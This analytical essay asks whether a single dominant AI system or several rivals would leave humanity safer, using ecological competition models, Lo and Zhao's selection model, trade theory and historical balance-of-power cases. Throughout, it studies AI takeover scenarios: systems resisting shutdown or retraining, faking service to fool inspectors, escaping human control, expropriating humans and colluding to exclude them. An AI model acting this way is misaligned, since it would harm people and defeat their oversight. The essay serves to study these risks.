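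By this test, A could become evolvable long before it could defeat B. The risk might also come from A's own copies. If they reproduced with small differences and some began to pursue their own goals, A would split into several rival systems, and no single system would hold A's lead over B.

### Do arms races end in victory?

Boudry also doubts that one system could dominate permanently. Parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, predators rarely eat all their prey, and the writers of computer viruses and of antivirus software have kept up with each other for decades. He thinks a feral AI would face a similar contest with well-behaved AI systems, and could win permanently only if it improved too fast for anyone to respond.

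These examples are less reassuring than they look, because biologists can study an arms race today only if neither side has won it. A parasite that wiped out its only host would be gone too. Encounters between species with no shared history often end differently. After people accidentally brought the brown tree snake to Guam in the mid-twentieth century, it wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had evolved without such a predator. Boudry himself mentions that early humans drove several large animals to extinction, though he attributes this to the huge difference in intelligence.

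A and B would resemble old enemies if they had developed side by side, each facing the other's attacks from the start. They would be more like the snake and the birds if A suddenly gained an ability that B had never had to defend against. Boudry's argument is therefore strongest when leads are short and progress is gradual.

### Where the comparison with nature fails

AI systems can plan, and this may be the most important difference. A predator that has eaten most of its prey usually turns to other food, because the last few animals are too hard to find. A system that expected B to recover might search for the last backup even if that took great effort. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of Boudry's essay, argues that it is hard to get rid of something that reproduces, and gives as evidence that humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.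 (Humans have also eradicated rinderpest, a disease of cattle.) But smallpox had survived every natural change for many centuries before a planned worldwide campaign eradicated it in little more than a decade.

Planning can also prevent elimination. Biology largely fixes the competition coefficients of bacteria, but A and B could choose theirs by deciding whether to trade, ignore each other or attack. B and C could foresee a danger and form an alliance, which algae cannot do.

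AI systems can also copy each other's traits. Boudry and Friederich observe that in the standard case of evolution, creatures inherit traits only from their parents, whereas AI developers constantly borrow from competitors. Bacteria also acquire genes from outside their own lineage, but they cannot study a rival and choose which traits to copy.

Copying has two opposite effects in the competition equations. It makes B as good as A, so A is less likely to win through superior ability. But it also makes the two more alike, so they compete for the same chips and customers. If B copied everything, both competition coefficients would approach 1 and the carrying capacities would become equal. Neither system would then have superior ability or a separate niche to protect it, so chance or a deliberate attack would decide which survived.

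Merging is rarer in nature than in AI development. The mitochondria that power human cells descend from independent bacteria that came to live inside another cell. Biologists count such events among the major transitions in evolution, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) reports only seven or eight of these transitions in almost four billion years. AI developers routinely combine models. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* describes an approach in which models compete, cooperate and pass on their abilities by merging. The competition equations have no term for a merger, such as the joint successor that A and B might build to settle a conflict.

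Finally, people or AI systems can redesign an AI system in one large step, whereas evolution mostly works through small changes, each of which has to be good enough to survive. B's developers could replace its whole design over a few months, or adapt it to run on chips that A doesn't use. B might then escape a competition that it would lose according to the equations. A could likewise be redesigned to compete for a resource that only B had depended on. The capacities can change too, since AI companies can build new power stations and chip factories, while Gause's *Paramecium* had to live on the bacteria he gave them.

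## Whether humans would stay useful to one system or to several

People would have to live with the outcome whether system A wins or A, B and C all survive. A system that cared about people might look after them even if they were useless to it. One that didn't care would keep them only if it needed them, and it could need them in four ways:

- As workers, people do jobs that the systems cannot yet do.
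- As repairers, they restart systems after failures and supply them with chips and electricity.
- As trading partners, they sell things that a system could make itself, but only by giving up something more valuable.
- As allies, they help one system against another.

Being useful is limited protection, because a system needs only a certain number of people, and only until it finds a substitute.

### Workers

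Today's AI systems depend on people to mine metals, build chip factories and replace broken servers. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that humans may remain better than AI at some valuable activities even after AI surpasses them at most others. If an AI system can do all but 1% of the work of running a power station, but the station stops without that 1%, the system still needs the people who do it, though it could do without everyone else.

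A system that needs human workers has to treat them better if other systems also want to hire them. Suppose a worker produces $100 a day for any system that employs them and needs $30 a day to live. If system A is the only employer, it can offer $31 or force people to work. If systems B and C also need workers, they can outbid A until the wage approaches $100. But once a robot can do the same work for $20, none of the three has a reason to pay a person even $31.

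Competition between systems therefore raises wages while the work lasts, but it may also end that work sooner. B would gain an advantage over A by being the first to replace workers who might strike or spy for a rival. A system with no rivals could replace them more slowly.

### Repairers in Lo and Zhao's model

People might be harder to replace as repairers, because a system is least able to help itself when it needs repair. The writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat humans kindly because they would depend on humans to exist. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to examine when natural selection would lead to such treatment.

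The model groups AI systems into lineages, which are families that share weights, training or infrastructure, so all members of a lineage can fail together. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026. A fault in something they shared could have stopped all of those agents.

The model's unit of AI is the instance, a fixed amount of computing power. Its unit of time is the AI generation, one cycle of training and deployment that lasts from a few months to a year. In each generation, an instance either spends part of its resources on a service to humans, which makes it *aligned*, or spends everything on producing more instances, which makes it *self-directed*. "Aligned" here describes what an instance does, whatever its values are.

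Most generations are normal, but occasionally a shock hits the whole lineage. If humans help only after shocks, an instance has on average this many successors in the next generation:

| | Shock | Normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | s × h_H + h_A | m × (1 − c) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A | m |

- m is the number of successors a self-directed instance has in a normal generation.
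- c is the share of its output that an aligned instance gives up to serve humans.
- h_H is human restoration capacity, the number of successors an instance gains if humans restore it after a shock.
- h_A is the number of successors it has after a shock without human help.
- s is targeting accuracy, the probability that humans restore an aligned instance. They restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.

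If humans help all instances equally (s = 1/2), selection eliminates alignment, because aligned instances bear a disadvantage and get no offsetting advantage over the others. This is true even if aligned instances make humanity richer and better at repairing AI, because the self-directed lineages benefit just as much.

If humans favour aligned instances, alignment works like insurance. Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of a shock, alignment reduces output by 10%, humans never help the wrong instance, and no lineage can restore itself. An entirely self-directed lineage grows fastest at first, but the first shock wipes it out. An entirely aligned lineage survives but produces 10% less in every normal generation. Over 50 generations with one shock, a lineage in which 20% of instances are aligned ends up about 13 times as large as the entirely aligned one.

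Lo and Zhao show that the aligned share with the fastest long-run growth is

f* = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p) × (h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance. From this the formula subtracts the help that self-directed instances receive by mistake, and then the lineage's ability to recover by itself. In the example, f* is 0.02/0.10, or 20%. It falls to about 15% if targeting accuracy is 95%. If accuracy is perfect but the lineage has a tenth of the human capacity for restoration, f* is about 10%.

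Selection favours some alignment only if humans are accurate enough:

s > ((1 − p) × c × (1 + h_A/h_H) + p) / ((1 − p) × c + 2p)

It also requires that the lineage is not too good at restoring itself:

h_A/h_H < (2s − 1) × p / ((1 − p) × c) − (1 − s)

In the example, the lineage has an incentive to serve people only if accuracy is above about 86%, even when it cannot restore itself at all. Once its capacity to restore itself reaches about 20% of human capacity, even perfect accuracy does not give it that incentive. AI could therefore lose the incentive long before it could do without people.

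### How the incentive could disappear

A lineage can deliberately improve its own capacity. With perfect targeting, each unit of output used to serve humans yields h_H/c units of restoration, or ten times h_H in the example. If backup power stations and repair robots yield more restoration per unit of output, selection favours them instead, and the aligned share drops to zero at once.

Growth alone can have the same effect if all AI instances share a fixed amount of human help. Suppose a lineage's own capacity is 5% of the human capacity available to each instance. If the AI population grows fivefold, each instance gets a fifth as much human help, and the ratio rises to 25%, which is above the limit.

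Humans may also stop being selective. Finding out which instances behaved well takes effort, and when everyone shares the benefits equally, people who leave the work to others do better. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among people, which would take many human generations, but companies and governments could learn to free-ride much faster.

Punishing self-directed instances doesn't reliably solve the problem. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, serving humans uses up 10% of an instance's output, faking service uses up 15%, escaping human control uses up 20%, and inspectors misjudge 10% of instances. Selection then favours genuine service only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's successors. If the penalty is smaller, instances do better by accepting the punishment. A larger penalty favours faking, because inspectors sometimes punish honest instances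 by mistake, whereas successful fakers always avoid punishment.

### Why some alignment can be too little

Lo and Zhao give the growth rate of the human population as

γ + Λ × (f × β₊ − (1 − f) × β₋)

Here γ is the growth rate without AI, and f is the aligned share. β₊ is the benefit from aligned activity, and β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity. Λ measures how strongly AI affects people, and it rises with the number of AI instances per person.

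If Λ can grow without limit, people need an aligned share above β₋/(β₊ + β₋), which is half when benefit and harm are equally large. In the earlier example, selection never favours an aligned share above 20%. If AI in that example can outgrow humanity without human help, people would therefore survive only if aligned activity did more than four times as much good as the same amount of self-directed activity did harm.

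If people need an aligned share of even 10%, the minimum accuracy in the example rises from 86% to 92%, and the maximum ratio of AI to human restoration capacity falls from 20% to 10%.

In this model, an AI population that cannot restore itself at all cannot eliminate humanity. If the human population shrinks, fewer people can make repairs, so each shock removes more of the AI population. As the AI population shrinks, it does less harm to humans, which keeps the human population from falling to zero.

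When AI can recover from shocks without human help, the result may depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated a race in which a growing human population becomes better at repairs, which encourages alignment, while a growing AI population does more harm. People won within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. In one of those wins, AI suffered five shocks in the first human generation. In a run that ended badly for people, it suffered only one in that period, so the AI population grew too large before alignment could catch up.

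Nobody has measured the quantities in the model, so these figures are not forecasts. Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI could not restore itself. The favoured alignment was enough for people in only 2.4% of the combinations. That share rose to 36% when humans also gave their favoured instances a bonus of 20% of normal output in every normal generation. This suggests that regular rewards for good behaviour could do more than selective rescue after rare disasters.

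### When a lineage acts as one system

The insurance works because some instances in a lineage serve humans while others don't. This may not describe A, whose copies act as one party. Lo and Zhao also consider a lineage whose instances all do the same thing in each generation. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. With the example's 2% and 10%, their condition implies that alignment would survive only if humans were at least 99.4% accurate, even if the lineage could not restore itself.

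But a system that acts as one party can plan, so it can recognize without natural selection that killing its repair crews is a bad idea. It would probably protect them until it had replaced them, and it would have good reason to work on replacing them.

If A is the only system, humans can refuse to restart it after a failure, but they have no more helpful system to restart instead. By then, their hospitals and food supply might also depend on A. If several systems remain, humans can restore the helpful ones first. But the systems could also repair each other, so they could become independent of people even if none could recover alone, unless the same failure hit all of them.

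### Chakraborty's mutualism model

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, reaches more hopeful conclusions. In the model, humans and AI are partners that affect each other physically, psychologically and socially. Each side supplies something the other demands, conflict carries a penalty, and governance steadies the relationship. Chakraborty derives conditions under which the two sides settle into the same state of coexistence from any starting point.

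In Chakraborty's simulations, governed partnership leads to a high degree of coexistence and hardly any domination. With too little or too much governance, one side may dominate, both may get stuck in an arrangement with few benefits, or AI development may stall.

The stable coexistence depends on the assumption that each side supplies what the other demands. A simpler pair of equations shows how much this matters. Suppose human welfare settles at 1 plus half of AI's level, and AI's level settles at 1 plus half of human welfare. Both end up at 2. If human welfare instead settles at 1 minus half of AI's level, and the other equation stays the same, human welfare ends up at 0.4 and AI's level at 1.2. This outcome is just as stable as the first, but much worse for people.

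Chakraborty's results therefore cannot show that AI would keep needing humans, or that governance would still work once AI was powerful enough to resist it. Lo and Zhao's model is more useful on the first point because it allows AI's need for humans to disappear. In Chakraborty's simulations, domination remains possible if governance is too weak, even when both sides have something to offer.

### How both sides could gain from trade

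People may have something to sell even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI instance and a person can each spend an hour either writing software or inspecting machines:

| | Software written in an hour | Machines inspected in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI instance | $100 worth | 20 |
| Person | $1 worth | 2 |

Each inspection costs the AI $5, because it could have written $5 worth of software in the same time. The same inspection costs the person only 50 cents. The person therefore has a *comparative advantage* in inspecting machines, despite being ten times slower at it.

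Suppose they agree on a price of $2 per inspection. The person inspects two machines in an hour and earns $4 instead of $1. The AI uses the six minutes it saves to write another $10 worth of software, so after paying the $4 it is $6 better off. Salib and Goldstein expect such trades to remain possible for longer than many people think. As AI labour becomes more valuable, an AI gives up more by spending time on simple tasks, which is a reason to leave those tasks to humans.

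### Why the gain can vanish

Now suppose the food, land and energy that sustain the person for an hour could run another AI instance for an hour. A would gain $6 by trading with the person, but it could gain $100 by taking these resources and running another instance. Even if the resources could run only a tenth of an instance, A would gain $10 by taking them. Trading would gain A more only if they could run less than 6% of an instance.

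This can happen without anyone stealing anything. The AI will pay less than $5 for an inspection, so the person can earn at most $10 an hour. If the resources the person needs to live are for sale, the AI can bid up to $100 for them. The person still has a comparative advantage and work, but cannot afford to live. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but the wage can be too low to support the worker. This is why there are fewer horses than there used to be, although a horse can still pull a cart.

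A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* reaches the same conclusion for AI that can fully replace human workers while using fewer physical resources. But the commenter also concedes that AI may never become cheap enough or easy enough to multiply. If chips are scarce and farmland is plentiful, the resources that feed a person cannot run another copy of the AI, so trade remains worthwhile. This could be true for some years after AI surpasses people, but trade would be less secure once AI could turn farmland into solar plants and chip factories.

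The standard theory also assumes that neither side can rob the other. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* says this is unlikely to hold for a superintelligence, which could force people to work or take their property. The post also quotes Yudkowsky on the idea that an AI could easily spare Earth a little sunlight. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but the AI would still lose by leaving it to people if it could make more from that light than they could.

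A might attempt a robbery even if it would probably fail. In the example, if A would lose only its trade with the person by failing, it would try for $100 whenever its chance of success was above 6%. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* describes a case in which an AI would accept a one-in-fifty-thousand chance of success. According to the paper, comparative advantage will make an AI trade with people who already have reliable protection, but will not provide that protection.

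### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

Salib and Goldstein hope that trade can provide some of the protection. They start from present law, under which companies own AI systems. If an AI's goals overlap 40% with its owner's, the owner would prefer an AI whose goals overlap 80%, and so has a reason to switch off or retrain the one it has. That gives the AI a reason to resist. Each side then does best by disabling the other, although both would be better off with peace.

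Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack is worth 1. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that they could trade with people. If years of trade add 5 to the value of peace, then as long as one side stays peaceful, the other gets 8 by staying peaceful too and only 4 by attacking.

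They propose many small deals between humans and AI systems, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. They don't rely on a contract in which the two sides promise not to destroy each other, since no one would be left to sue if either side broke it. They also doubt that simply giving AI systems a right not to be switched off would keep the peace, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI improved, and it would give AI systems something only by taking it from humans.

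In the illustration, trade makes peace possible, but each side should still attack if it expects the other to. Peace also depends on how much a victory is worth. If A could use humanity's resources so well that a one-sided attack was worth 10 instead of 4, attacking would again be the better choice. Trade rights are therefore most promising while AI systems are moderately powerful and still gain a lot from people.

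### Would AI systems respect human property?

If several AI systems remain, they may need rules against seizing each other's property, and these rules might also protect people. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that everyone has a reason to oppose expropriation, even when it would be easy to carry out, because anyone could be next.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page on their book's website. They expect AI systems to make rules for each other and leave humans out. They compare this to how people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer would steal from them, and to how European settlers enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from others. AI systems might be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or build a new AI together that both trust. People could not take part in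 such deals because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one.

Human ownership of an AI economy has been compared to a city that legally belongs to mice. By law, the people who live there must follow the mice's decisions and use most of the property for the mice's benefit. Few people would expect this arrangement to last, though no one can say when or how it would end.

If one AI system took human property because humans are weak, the others would have reason to worry, since they may one day be weak compared with it. They would have nothing to fear if it took the property because humans are not AI. A rule that exempts AI systems would be easy to apply, so Guive's argument probably protects weaker AI systems better than it protects people. The argument would give people more security if AI systems already shared courts, banks and contracts with them, because replacing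 these would then also put the systems' own claims at risk.

### Allies

If several AI systems compete for power, humans could be useful to one of them by joining its side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humans to small states, which often gain influence in international politics by joining coalitions.

Suppose the side with more total capability wins. AI system A has 1.7 units of capability, B has 1, C has 0.6, and humans have 0.2. A is stronger than B and C together, at 1.7 to 1.6, but if humans join B and C, that side has 1.8 and wins. Humans hold less than 6% of the total capability but decide the outcome, so both sides have a reason to offer them something.

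This influence may not last long. If the capability of all three systems doubles every four months while human capability stays the same, a year later A has 13.6 units, and B and C together have 12.8. The gap is then 0.8 units, too large for the humans' 0.2 to change which side is stronger. Humans could remain important for longer if they held something that doesn't depend on general ability, such as physical control of a power station that supplies A.

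Being a valuable ally is also dangerous for people. A might attack them to weaken B and C, or win over some countries and turn them against the rest. B could promise to protect people in return for their help, then break the promise after A's defeat. If one system wins, people have no rival system left to ally with.

### Are several systems safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for several systems relies largely on an example in which each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. With three such systems and independent chances, the probability that at least one shares human values rises to 27%, but the probability that at least two do is only 2.8%. Three systems are therefore better than one if a single system that shares human values can protect people, but worse if protecting them takes a majority.

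With a hundred systems, a friendly majority is practically impossible, so the case for several systems depends on whether a minority can protect humanity. A friendly system, C, might do so if systems A and B could not defeat it without heavy losses, because C could demand human safety as part of any deal. If A and B could disable C, it could do little to protect people.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this reasoning. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, they write that if one AI in ten were good, people might get a tenth of the universe through a deal made on their behalf. But they consider 10% far too high for today's methods. If each system had a 0.1% chance of being good, the chance that at least one was good would be about 0.3% with three systems and less than 10% with a hundred.

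Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that unfriendly systems would keep people for their usefulness. For people to survive in the long run, keeping them would have to be the most efficient way to achieve one of an AI's goals, and they think this is almost never the case. An AI whose goals included cheerful conversation, for instance, could build a machine that provides it more efficiently than a person can.

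Their argument is convincing for a system that can easily redesign almost anything. It is less convincing for the period just after A, B and C emerge, when people still run the mines and power stations. To stay useful then, people only need to be better than the substitutes that actually exist.

Several systems can also harm people without intending to. If one system attacks the electricity grid that supplies another, hospitals lose power too. If such conflicts had a 1% chance per year of destroying humanity, people would have about a 60% chance of surviving for 50 years. At 5% per year, that chance would fall to about 8%, which is worse than the 10% chance of a friendly single winner. A single system has no AI rivals to fight, so any danger it poses comes mainly from its own goals.

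People could benefit from having several systems for a few years, while each system seeks their support, and then face a single winner or an agreement that excludes them. If the rivals build a joint successor, people lose their role as allies without any fighting.

### Losing influence without a conflict

People could also lose their influence by relying on AI more and more, a process known as gradual disempowerment. Lo and Zhao cite 2025 work on it by Kulveit and colleagues and add a small model. In the model, people who keep the skills and equipment to manage without AI give up part of their output in normal times, but only they get through an AI failure. The share of people who remain independent equals the probability of a failure during a human generation divided by the fraction of output they give up.

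Suppose people who stay independent of AI produce 30% less, and there are 50 AI generations in each human generation. If AI fails in 1% of AI generations, everyone stays independent. If it fails in only 0.2%, about 32% of people do. In Lo and Zhao's example, at least 40% must stay independent for humans to be able to penalize AI strongly enough. More reliable AI can therefore leave people with less control over it.

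Humans could lose influence faster if there are several systems. If system A's developer requires people to approve every important decision and system B's developer doesn't, B will act faster and may win A's customers. Armies and governments face the same pressure. A single system under careful human control would face less pressure, and could leave decisions to people even when that was inefficient. But if only a few people controlled it, they would no longer need anyone else's labour or taxes, and the rest of humanity could lose its influence even more completely.

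Competition between AI systems might also use up resources that people need. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren Millidge (2026) considers it possible that if there were many AI systems, they would copy themselves until they reached the limits of their resources. Every new copy would need electricity and land, and people would have to outbid the copies for both. A single system would have no rivals to keep up with, but it might still expand for its own purposes.

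People could own a falling share of the economy without becoming poor. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people owned 1% of it, they would have ten times as much as all of humanity has today. They could live well on that as long as someone enforced their property rights and they could still afford food and energy. People would not have to be useful for these conditions to hold, but the systems with the power to change the rules would have to choose not to.

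## Historical cases of systems with few powers

Like A, B and C, independent states can plan, bargain and attack, and no higher authority protects them from each other. Many theories of international politics predict that this will produce a balance of power, because states arm themselves or form alliances when one of them threatens to dominate. This roughly happened in Europe after 1500, but in ancient China one state conquered all the others.

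In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), Hui compares China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815 and asks why the two systems ended so differently. Both had frequent wars, shifting alliances and no effective authority above the states.

### How Qin eliminated six rivals

For about three centuries the Chinese states kept each other in check. Several became dominant for a time, then lost their position to a hostile alliance, a neighbour or internal division. Qin, in the far west, was one of the weaker powers and started only 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers between 656 and 357 BC.

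In 356 BC Qin began a series of reforms. It appointed officials by merit instead of birth, gave land to all registered men, and taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence. Its administration extended to individual households, so the court could conscript soldiers from the whole country. Qin borrowed most of these measures from earlier powers but applied them more thoroughly. From 356 to 221 BC it started 51 of the 95 wars involving great powers, and it won 47 of those 51.

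The other six states could have stopped Qin by uniting. According to Hui, their joint strength exceeded Qin's until about 257 BC, when Qin held half the territory in the system. But they responded to Qin's 51 wars with only eight alliances. Three of these defeated Qin, though not decisively, and Qin beat or broke up the other five. Meanwhile, the six states fought each other in 27 of the 95 wars. They also recognised the danger late, because one of them, Qi, was the leading power from 341 BC and Qin did not catch up with it until 288. Qin stood out as the main threat only after an alliance crushed Qi in 284 BC.

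Qin also used deception to divide its enemies. In 312 BC, when the two strongest states, Qi and Chu, were allied against it, Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of land (one *li* is about half a kilometre) to leave the alliance. Chu accepted but received only 6 *li*. It attacked Qin in anger, Qi did not intervene, and Chu lost the war and more land. In 247 BC an alliance under a general from Wei pushed Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Between 230 and 221 BC Qin conquered the six states one after another.

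Qin won even though it was not the early leader. It learned from stronger states and gained from their wars with each other. If AI systems A and B exhausted themselves in a fight, C might likewise be the only one left.

Qin also made it hard for its rivals to recover. It killed defeated soldiers in large numbers and turned conquered states into prefectures, which was easier because those states already had organised administrations. A could similarly absorb B's data centres if they used the same kinds of chips and software as its own.

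Although Qin abolished the other states, it still needed their people as farmers, labourers and soldiers. It demanded so much from them that they rebelled soon after the first emperor's death, and the dynasty fell in 206 BC. The next dynasty rebuilt the empire, so unification outlasted Qin. Rebellion would be less of a threat to an AI system that no longer needed human workers.

### Why no European power did the same

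Hui argues that France and the Habsburgs, the first powers to seek domination in Europe, raised armies in ways that weakened their own states. They hired mercenaries, took out loans they could not sustain, and sold public offices. This produced troops and money quickly but used up future revenue, and unpaid soldiers mutinied. Even the winners of a war could rarely hold and tax what they conquered. European rulers also seldom slaughtered defeated armies, partly because they might later need the enemy as an ally.

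Napoleon came close to repeating Qin's success. The French Revolution had introduced conscription, national taxation and promotion by merit, and by 1810 France dominated most of the continent. But allies supplied about half of the 600,000 troops Napoleon took into Russia in 1812, and some of these allies later changed sides. Qin had raised 600,000 troops against Chu from its own population, even though France alone may have had more people than all the Chinese states together. France's sudden reforms also alarmed its neighbours more than Qin's gradual ones had, and Britain was rich enough to lure France's allies away.

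The comparison shows that a balance of power is not automatic, but it cannot prove which of the many differences between China and Europe mattered most. Hui rejects geography as an explanation because China also had mountain ranges and large rivers. But none of Qin's rivals had a barrier like the English Channel, which kept Napoleon from reaching Britain. B might protect itself similarly by keeping working copies on computers that A could not access.

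### Balancing in other parts of the world

In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007), Wohlforth, Little and colleagues examined eight cases from more than two thousand years of history and concluded that the evidence contradicts any theory in which systems of states tend towards balance.

*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) studies premodern or non-European systems because scholars had developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, and more evidence from Europe could not show whether it held elsewhere. The cases include Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The book also covers ancient China, but Hui wrote that chapter, so the book is not independent confirmation of her account.

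The cases repeatedly ended in hegemony, meaning that one state controlled the foreign policy of others. The group did not pick the cases at random, so they can't be used to estimate how often balancing fails in general. Hegemony is also less than elimination. Korea and Vietnam, for example, continued to exist under the overlordship of Ming China. B might similarly keep running while A decided whom B could deal with.

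Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons why balancing can fail. Each state would prefer to leave the effort to others. For example, if stopping A would take resources worth 10 and benefit B and C by 8 each, neither would gain by acting alone, but they would gain 6 between them by acting together. States may also disagree about who the main threat is, and by weakening one ambitious power they may help another. They may fail to copy a rival's successful reforms because those reforms would hurt powerful groups at home.

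Another reason is that conquest sometimes makes the conqueror stronger. In the earlier coalition example, A's 1.7 units of capability gave it a 63% chance against C's 1 unit. If A first takes over B, which also has 1 unit, and can use all of B's capability, its chance against C rises to 73%. If it can use only a tenth, its chance rises only to 64%. Ancient empires differed greatly in how well they governed and taxed what they conquered. An AI system might be unusually good at using what it captures, because it could run copies of itself on captured chips.

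New powers can restore a balance after the old ones have failed to keep it. Russia and the United States helped do this in Europe when they entered its conflicts from outside. New AI projects could do the same for B and C, unless A could prevent them.

Nexon's *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) reviewed four books on the subject and also found strong evidence against treating balance as the normal condition of international politics. B and C might well form a coalition against A, but they have little historical reason to count on it.

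### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States could build the weapon, and it did not use this lead to stop its main rival from catching up.

Some Americans and Britons thought the United States should use its early lead in atomic weapons to attack or threaten potential rivals. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviets with war unless they accepted international control of atomic energy.

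The American government tried to negotiate such control. Under the Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. Each side asked the other to take the greater risk, a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes. In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Soviet opposition in the Security Council then kept it from taking effect.

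One reason for American restraint was the country's small arsenal. The United States had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the early bombs were stored unassembled, and that 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Through 1948, only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

A larger attack might still have failed. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. But it did not expect the bombing alone to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The United States therefore had a long lead in a technology that looked decisive, but did not have a decisive strategic advantage.

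American officials also thought they had more time. In September 1949, about three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. Officials also did not know where all the Soviet nuclear facilities were. A surprise attack on a recent ally would have been hard to justify to a public that had just come through a world war, and in 1950 President Truman publicly rejected preventive war as a weapon of dictators. Historians can document these considerations, but not how the United States would have acted if one had been missing.

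### Which restraints would bind an AI system

Bostrom thinks the United States might have established a singleton, either by striking every rival nuclear programme or by using its bombs as a bargaining chip for a strong world government. He expects an AI with a decisive advantage to be less hesitant. Wu lists four restraints on human organisations that Bostrom thinks might be weaker in an AI:

- Bounded utility: beyond a certain point, people gain little from having more.
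- Non-maximizing decision rules: people may follow a rule, such as never attacking first, even when breaking it would pay.
- Confusion and uncertainty: leaders may not understand how strong they are or what would follow from an attack.
- Coordination problems: presidents, generals and voters have to agree, or at least not obstruct each other.

Bounded utility could make A much less willing to attack. Under the earlier rule for when to attack, if peace is worth 50 and failure is worth 0, A needs an 83% chance of success when victory is worth 60, but only 5% when it is worth 1,000.

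Wu finds Bostrom's argument plausible but objects that power is not always worth pursuing, even for an AI that would find it useful. An AI with several goals might serve them better overall by doing something other than trying to control the world. The other restraints may not disappear either. Developers can train a model to follow rules, and A could be uncertain about B's defences however rationally it reasoned. Whether A would have coordination problems depends on whether its copies act as one party.

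Some of the American reasons might not apply to A. The shortage of bombs might have no equivalent, since A could easily copy a working cyberweapon. A would still have trouble finding every target if B had hidden backups. The Soviet army's threat to Western Europe would have a counterpart if B could damage something A needed, such as its electricity supply. Wu estimates that the computers behind AlphaGo in 2016 used about 164 kilowatts, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain, and today's data centres use far more. Public opinion and the law would restrain A only if its training had made it care about them or if they influenced the people who controlled it.

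The most important objection is that the case is weak evidence of how anyone behaves with a decisive advantage. Wu notes that the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union was too small to make the Americans dominant. Their restraint is better evidence that a large technical lead can fall short of dominance than that a dominant power would hold back.

### Two great powers or several

During the Cold War, political scientists debated whether a world with two great powers was more stable than a multipolar world, which has three or more. Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that a world with two was more stable. In his account, each power knows who its main rival is and watches it everywhere, so it usually responds to even small gains. Neither depends heavily on allies, so losing an ally does not upset the balance. With several powers, each may wait for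 another to deal with a threat.

Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer took the opposite view in the same year, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. They called a system stable if no member becomes dominant, most members survive, and no large-scale war breaks out. Additional powers create more relationships, so two states that disagree about one matter may be partners in another. With three equal powers, each can also give half of its attention to each of the others, but with eleven it can give only a tenth. Deutsch and Singer thought this division of attention would slow arms races and make it harder for a quarrel to escalate.

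The argument about attention gives little reason to expect stability among three AI systems, because each could still concentrate on two rivals and could run more copies of itself to watch them. Deutsch and Singer also accepted that multipolar systems eventually destroy themselves as members disappear, though they thought two-power systems were less stable in both the short and the long run. If each of three powers had an independent 1% chance of elimination per year, the chance that all three would survive for 50 years would be about 22%.

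Later tests gave mixed results. In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published a study of the great powers from 1820 to 1965. They found that war was more common when power was more concentrated in the nineteenth century, but less common in the twentieth. In 1981 Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found that no particular distribution of power reliably predicted war or peace between 1816 and 1965.

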